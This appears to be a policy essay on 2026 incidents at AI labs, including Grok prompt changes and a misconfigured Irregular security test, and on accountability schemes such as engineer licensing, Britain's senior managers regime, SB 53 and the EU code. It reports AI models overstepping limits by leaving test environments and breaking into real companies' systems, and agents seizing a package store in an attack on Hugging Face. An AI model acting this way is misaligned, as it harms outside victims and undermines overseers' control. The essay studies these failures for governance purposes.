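In another scandal around the start of 2026, users got Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. X first limited image generation to paying customers, then in January blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Controls on who may edit a prompt could do little about this, because the company had chosen to release the feature that caused it. Neither failure shows whether employees have since changed Grok's instructions without approval.

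Judging from xAI's short statements, the most likely remedy for the February and May incidents is software that prevents anyone from publishing a new prompt until a second, named person approves it. Training might have helped the employee in February, who apparently didn't know to ask. Training or an examination would have helped less in May, because a person who bypasses a review usually knows that it exists.

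A second approver would also be a weak safeguard against a change the owner wanted. Musk had complained in June 2025 that Grok was parroting the mainstream media, and some of July's instructions pushed the chatbot in the direction he seemed to favour. A reviewer whose job depended on Musk would have needed considerable courage to reject them.

### One wrong setting and four labs

Meta and Google's trouble in 2026 began during tests run by an outside contractor, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack. OpenAI and Anthropic also use Irregular, and their three break-ins that year happened during its tests too.

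In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company concentrates on one test, which measured whether a model could help a dishonest employee reach a company's confidential data:

1. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the target company. They normally check that no real business uses such a name, but they missed a little-known website that did.
2. They gave the model the name and the internal addresses where it would find the simulated company.
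3. The test environment had a live internet connection, although the models believed they were in a simulation.
4. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful they went to the real website, took it for part of the exercise and broke in.

Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its monitoring software was little help because suspicious behaviour is normal in a hacking test.

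The open connection should have been much easier to find than the break-ins. It was presumably there in every run of that test with the same settings, so an engineer might have found it within a minute by trying to load an outside website before starting.

Nobody acted on it, possibly because Irregular's engineers regarded an open connection as normal while a lab assumed there wasn't one. Irregular sometimes allows controlled internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it. A source told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The engineers were also in a hurry, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

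### How Meta and Google assigned responsibility

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Outside organisations its model entered | One | Three, in May |
| When it confirmed this | 5 August | 18 September |
| Cause it gave | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | A flaw in its testing partner's process |
| What it said about its model | The model behaved much like those of other developers | The model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real |
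| What it promised or reported | A "full retrospective" | Irregular had changed its tests |

Hamit (2026) reports Meta's account in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, so its own staff had not noticed it. In its statement, Meta did not identify the model or say how far the model had gone. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the victim's internal systems.

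It was fair to blame Irregular for the setting, but Meta had chosen the contractor and supplied a model capable of hacking. By Rickover's standard, Meta was still responsible for checking that the test was safe.

Google confirmed its three incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not regarded them as misalignment, because Gemini stopped by itself, and saw no need for a public announcement, because the victims suffered no harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google believed its safety checks had worked as intended. Google did contact the victims, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity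 firm, Google confirms*.

The first safeguard was to keep the model away from real companies. It failed in three separate runs, and Gemini stopped only after it had got in. It is good that Gemini stopped, and Google was right to mention it, but this is a poor reason to say that the checks worked. Excusing the failure because no harm followed is an example of normalisation of deviance.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the four disclosures stemmed largely from one badly configured test at one supplier, and that people misread them as four labs separately losing control of their models. This is a useful correction to the count, but the labs' supervision of contractors remains a concern, since four well-funded companies relied on the same test environment and none of them appears to have checked the connection.

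### What Irregular said, and when

Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight". It paused the tests after finding the problem, and it told the labs about one another's incidents, according to OpenAI. It also promised to recheck invented names before each run, agree each test's setup with customers in writing and have people read more of the logs.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular's post gives no dates, names nobody responsible for the fixes and offers outsiders no way to verify them. He also disputes the company's claim that the cases were "not materially separate incidents", since each victim had its own break-in, even though the cases may share a cause.

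Irregular was not open about how many clients the problem had affected. It told the labs in late July, but in early August it declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month it wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until September. Confidentiality may explain this, since clients usually decide what a contractor can disclose about their products. It also means the public cannot count on a testing company to report a failure at a lab that pays it.

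Naming people to be responsible for the internet setting would probably have helped most here, although that too is inference. If one person at the lab and one at Irregular had been required to confirm the setting before each test, they would have discovered that they disagreed about it. Training the two companies' staff together might have exposed the same disagreement. An examination probably would not have, because Irregular's engineers are security specialists and the check required no unusual skill.

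Contracts could make that owner's job easier. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, notes that testing contracts usually define the targets and limits but assume that the test environment works as expected. It proposes that every test record the version and configuration used and who approved them. A contractor that later found a fault could then tell each customer which of that customer's tests were affected.

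On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, CISA, NIST and the NSA, issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. *Key Practices* advises developers to limit agents to a strict list of approved network addresses where possible, and to test their controls before relying on them. Such a list would also have blocked access to the real website, even though nobody had noticed its name. The agencies also want leaders to be satisfied with a risk assessment before a test starts or resumes, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

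Google's reasons for staying quiet do not fit this advice well. The agencies define an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that broke the limits on its task. An agent that exploits a human configuration error can meet that definition even if it is not trying to cause harm and stops by itself. The agencies also recommend notifying the government and sharing information publicly. But all ten practices are voluntary, so a lab that ignores them faces no penalty.

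## Proposals to license AI engineers and hold named managers responsible

The labs' reports on the break-ins of 2026 name almost nobody. Some lawyers would change this by regulating people as well as companies. One proposal is to license AI engineers, who could then lose their licences for careless work. Another is to copy British banking, where a named executive is responsible for each major risk.

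### A licence that an engineer could lose

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma says she thinks engineers would have built AI tools more carefully during the Covid-19 pandemic if they had risked losing their right to work. The paper opens with the hundreds of tools that developers produced to diagnose the disease or predict its course, some within four weeks. One review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, and other researchers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested their tools. Hospitals were already using some of the tools on patients.

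Her scheme would work as follows:

1. Congress would set up a federal licensing board of engineers and members of the public. She suggests giving it as many members who do not practise AI engineering as members who do.
2. The board would decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, while collecting data or testing a finished model might not. The board could change the definition over time or create several grades of licence.
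3. Applicants would need an approved education that included safety and ethics, and would have to prove their competence.
4. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards, with comments from the public.
5. Colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer. After an investigation and a hearing, the engineer could face a fine, retraining, limits on their work, or suspension or loss of the licence.

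Courts would also treat engineers differently. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonable person would have done and may ignore industry custom. In a malpractice case, the jury must compare the defendant with competent members of the same profession, and expert witnesses explain what those members normally do. This would protect a careful engineer whose system failed anyway, including one who followed a respectable minority view. A careless engineer would be easier to sue. People harmed by an AI product could sue the engineer without having a contract with them, and the engineer could not avoid liability with a disclaimer.

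Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. The standards could also require engineers to record their decisions, which would help a victim find where the mistake was made.

The licence is meant to give engineers grounds to refuse unsafe instructions. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if the doctor would have to neglect them. Likewise, an engineer whose manager wanted to skip a safety check could refuse on the grounds that this would be malpractice, and a company that insisted would itself risk being sued. The licence would belong to the engineer, who could keep it when moving to a rival or a start-up.

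Sharma would exempt academics, open-source volunteers and people in research labs because they are not building products for the public. The exemption leaves a serious gap for frontier labs. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the people testing it might not have needed a licence.

### Can anyone say what good AI engineering is?

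The legal scholar Bryan Choi has suggested treating software developers as professionals, but he doubts that a professional standard suits AI, because the field is young and its experts disagree. The security specialist Bruce Schneier sees the appeal of Sharma's idea but writes in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that it has never seemed feasible to him.

Sharma replies that disagreement is a reason to organise the profession, since the threat of malpractice suits would push engineers to agree on standards. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and no profession has rules for every case. Some errors in AI are already obvious, such as using data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz. Sharma (2023) adds in *Setting a Higher Bar* that engineers can already test data for bias and already practise red-teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its weaknesses.

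This is a good answer for the Covid tools, whose makers broke rules that statisticians already knew, but a weaker one for a lab that does not know how to control its next model. Sharma's example of a thorough standard is American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, whose fifth edition took thousands of experts six years. About 20 major models would appear in that time at a rate of one every 110 days.

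Judging engineers by custom could also excuse bad habits that everyone shares. For example, none of the four labs that used Irregular's hacking tests appears to have checked the internet connection. An engineer sued over one of the break-ins could have argued that leaving that check to the contractor was normal practice.

### Who would control the licences?

Licensed professionals have an interest in keeping newcomers out. Sharma accepts that some American licences are hard to justify, and cites a finding that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She also admits that medical boards, which are short of money, often fail to discipline bad doctors. She proposes generous funding, open disciplinary hearings, members of the public on the board, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission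 could also use competition law against a board that tried to restrict entry.

She argues that licensing companies or models would favour big firms more than licensing people would, because a licensed engineer could leave and start a competitor. But a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build, and a licence does little to help an engineer meet that cost. Engineers would gain more from being able to move between existing labs than from being able to start their own. The board would also need experts on frontier models, most of whom work or have worked for those labs.

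### What if the company makes the decision?

Many of the failures at AI labs began with executives. OpenAI's executives told staff to finish tests quickly after two employees had warned about poor supervision. Sharma argues that professional standards for engineers would still help, because boards and executives depend on engineers to tell them what is feasible, and the standards would let engineers reject a dangerous plan.

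A written standard might have helped those two employees, because they could have pointed to a rule that the tests broke. But they would still have needed someone to back them. Boeing's certifying staff had official authority to object, yet many felt undue pressure from management.

Sharma's comparison with other kinds of engineering is also of limited help. Many US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so most American engineers have no professional licence. Licences are common among engineers who design bridges and buildings, but those who design cars and aircraft often work without one. A company that builds AI models is more like a car manufacturer than a bridge design firm.

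### What if AI wrote the code?

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading labs, so a licensed engineer may approve work that no person wrote. Sharma might still hold that engineer responsible, judging by her argument about a case in structural engineering. In 1981 walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe change to the design, and later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants the same rule for whoever approves an AI product.

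The rule would still identify a responsible person if AI had written every line, but it could not ensure that this person understood the code. An engineer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 50 hours to review 20,000 lines. If the company allows one day, the engineer has to trust other AI systems to do most of the checking. The engineer could then become a scapegoat, like the safety driver in the Uber case, unless the standards also let engineers refuse to sign when they have too little time for the review.

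### Do licences and codes of ethics work?

Research on other occupations gives only modest support for licensing. In *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015), the White House and two government departments reviewed 12 studies of quality. Stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of them, and with higher prices in nine of 11 studies. In a 2000 study, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lax rules for dentists. Recruits from the strict states had no better teeth, though dental care there cost more.

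Most of these studies compare strict licensing with less strict licensing, whereas AI engineers have no licence. A study of American midwives in the early 20th century is more relevant because some states were introducing a licence for the first time. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. By then doctors knew that clean hands and instruments prevented infection, so states could test midwives on practices that saved lives. A lab's examiners could test engineers on isolating a model from the internet, but they have no comparable method for making a model safe when nobody is watching.

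A national body in the United States introduced a professional licensing examination for software engineers in 2013 and ended it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. This suggests that engineers and employers will not adopt licensing just because it is available. It shows little about compulsory licensing, because hardly any employer required the licence.

Sharma hopes that a profession would also change how engineers think, partly through a code of ethics. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested part of this idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the ACM, a large professional association for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short stories about ethical problems at work. They told some participants, but not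 a control group, to consider the code, and found no difference between the two groups' decisions.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If the groups were equal in size and half of the control group chose the ethical answer to a question, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 72% of the other group chose it. Combining the 11 stories makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect. The decisions were also imaginary, and no participant could lose a licence over a bad answer. The result is still good evidence against the minimal version of Sharma's proposal, in which a lab asks new staff to read a code and does nothing else.

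### Britain's named managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, states in *PS26/6* (2026) that the regime aims to make finance professionals individually accountable and hold them to expected standards of conduct.

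It has four main parts, three of which Curvestone, a software company that sells to financial firms, describes in similar terms:

1. Regulators must approve the people who hold a firm's most important posts. Each of these senior managers has a written statement of what they are responsible for.
2. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can punish that manager. They must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.
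3. The firm itself certifies other staff whose work could cause serious harm, and checks every year that they are still fit for the job.
4. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity, apply to nearly everyone at the firm.

In a Law Gazette article published shortly after the AI safety summit of November 2023, the British lawyers Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman proposed regulating anyone paid to develop AI, whatever their job title or degree. They suggested borrowing from financial regulation, under which British regulators can punish both a bank and its staff, so they wanted rules for AI companies as well.

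A lab under the senior managers regime would have to name in advance the people responsible for internal tests, outside contractors and incident response. After the attack on Hugging Face, a regulator could have asked the executive in charge of OpenAI's tests what they did when agents took control of the package store, and why testing resumed on 7 July. An executive in that position can stop a test, so holding them accountable is fairer than blaming whoever was on call. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has a written list of duties, but answers to the company, not a regulator.

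### How often regulators have punished a manager

British regulators have seldom used these powers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier running TSB's new computer system was ready. The move to that system had locked many customers out of their accounts, and regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million. Lawyers generally counted Abarca's fine as only the second on a senior manager in the regime's first seven years.

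The case is a useful precedent for labs that rely on outside testers. Meta blamed Irregular for a wrong setting that let Meta's model reach a real company. Under British rules, regulators could have asked which Meta executive was responsible for Irregular's work, and what that person had done to check it.

The small number of fines could mean that managers behave well because they fear punishment, or that regulators find such cases hard to prove. The law also allows a prison sentence of up to seven years for reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, but prosecutors do not appear to have used this provision.

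### What the official reviews found

In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other regulator that runs the regime, reviewed the regime's effects on banks and insurers. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving behaviour. Firms had some reason to please their regulator, and the survey could not show whether the regime had reduced scandals.

The government announced a wider review in December 2022, and the regulators published their first changes on 22 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) reports that companies had told the regulators the regime was broadly effective but that approvals, certification and routine administration were too burdensome. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior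 Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes shortening the regulators' three-month deadline for deciding whether to approve a new senior manager.

The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individuals accountable, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). They plan to remove certification and its yearly check from the main law, which would let regulators design something lighter, as Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) explains. After ten years, Britain is keeping the rules on named managers and loosening those on staff credentials. A country copying the regime for AI labs could reasonably start by holding named managers responsible.

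British regulators have also asked whether banks need a senior manager specifically for AI. The feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability*. Banks use AI in many departments, so one AI executive might have to answer for systems that other managers control. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that Members of Parliament have asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. At a frontier lab, building AI is the whole business, and several executives would need to divide the responsibility.

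### What the law requires by late 2026

Three US states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026): California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The EU has a code of practice that explains how companies can comply with its AI Act. None of the American or European rules described below requires AI engineers to hold a licence.

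| Rule | Duties on companies | Duties or rights of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents | Protection for staff who report serious risks |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Much like SB 53, with a more detailed framework and faster reports | No protection of its own for staff who report risks |
| SB 813, California, from January 2027 | None for labs that do not want an audit | None for engineers |
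| AB 1405, California, from 2029 | Auditors must register and be independent | Limits on who may work on an audit |
| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for risk, fund the work, encourage a healthy risk culture and use outside evaluators | Protection for staff who report risks to the authorities |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

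*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains SB 53 and the EU code to lab staff. SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers that have used a very large amount of computing power to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and can face a fine of up to $1 million for each breach of it. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement would cover some of the research work that Sharma's licence would not.

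Under SB 53, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It is debatable whether the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff saw around 26 May 2026 would qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have had until about 10 June to report it, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour limit would have ended on about 29 May.

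SB 53 protects individuals who report dangers but does not require them to pass a test or take a course. Staff in California who assess or manage risk can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients of these reports. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him for talking to METR, might therefore get little help from this part of the law, even if his account is right.

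Europe's code comes closest to the British approach. Under the code, companies should assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk to named levels of management. Executives who run research and product development should own the risks of that work, while another executive monitors them. This structure closely resembles the three lines of defence in a bank and includes a role for internal audit. Companies should also give risk staff enough resources, reward them for estimating risk correctly and let employees challenge decisions.

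Companies that signed the code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine the responsible executive.

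Legal duties to train staff are weaker. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies to make sure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, but did not set a course or an examination. In 2025 the European Commission proposed softening that duty.

### Auditors and a voluntary accord

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited work within the past year. They must also avoid business interests that could reasonably impair their judgment. Accenture could have trouble meeting this last condition if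 it wanted to audit Anthropic, because it sells services based on Anthropic's models.

SB 813 also creates a higher grade of auditor, called an independent verification organisation. A state assembly committee described these as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). No lab has to hire one, and for now labs can still assess their own systems, but an audit may help a lab in court. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026).

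It may soon lose that choice. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing these auditors inside frontier labs. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* by LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI objects to letting developers choose who checks them. British banks choose their own managers, but the regulator must approve them, and an AI regulator could similarly approve the auditors that developers choose.

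The federal government has preferred commitments over legal requirements. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the White House accord of 29 September as a voluntary agreement to "self-police". Six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble parts of the European code, but no court can enforce them, and the accord makes no executive personally liable.

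### The case for regulating the whole company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that regulation start with the company rather than the model. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan think that laws aimed at particular models soon become outdated. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. A law covering only models trained with a huge amount of computing power would almost certainly have missed it.

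A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but then companies would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends, for example, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Spending is easier for officials to measure, and small companies would be exempt. SB 53 already mixes the approaches by using both computing power and revenue.

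They compare a lab to a bank. Regulators watch the whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if it stops managing its money properly, whereas changes at a drug company don't make the pills it has already shipped more dangerous. A lab might similarly create risks that are not properties of a model, by failing to protect a secret algorithm, hiring a saboteur or quietly abolishing an internal safety check.

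The incidents of 2026 support this argument. The shared login at OpenAI and the open connection at Irregular were faults in how people had set up the work. Licensing the engineers might have made them more careful, but it would not have settled who could stop a test or made two companies agree on a setting. A regulator that examined the whole operation could have asked about both.

A spending threshold could miss a company that finds a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what a covered company should have to do. ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework. It says the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using criteria that officials have not specified. If that is right, the government can stop a release but has given the labs no standard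 to train their staff on.
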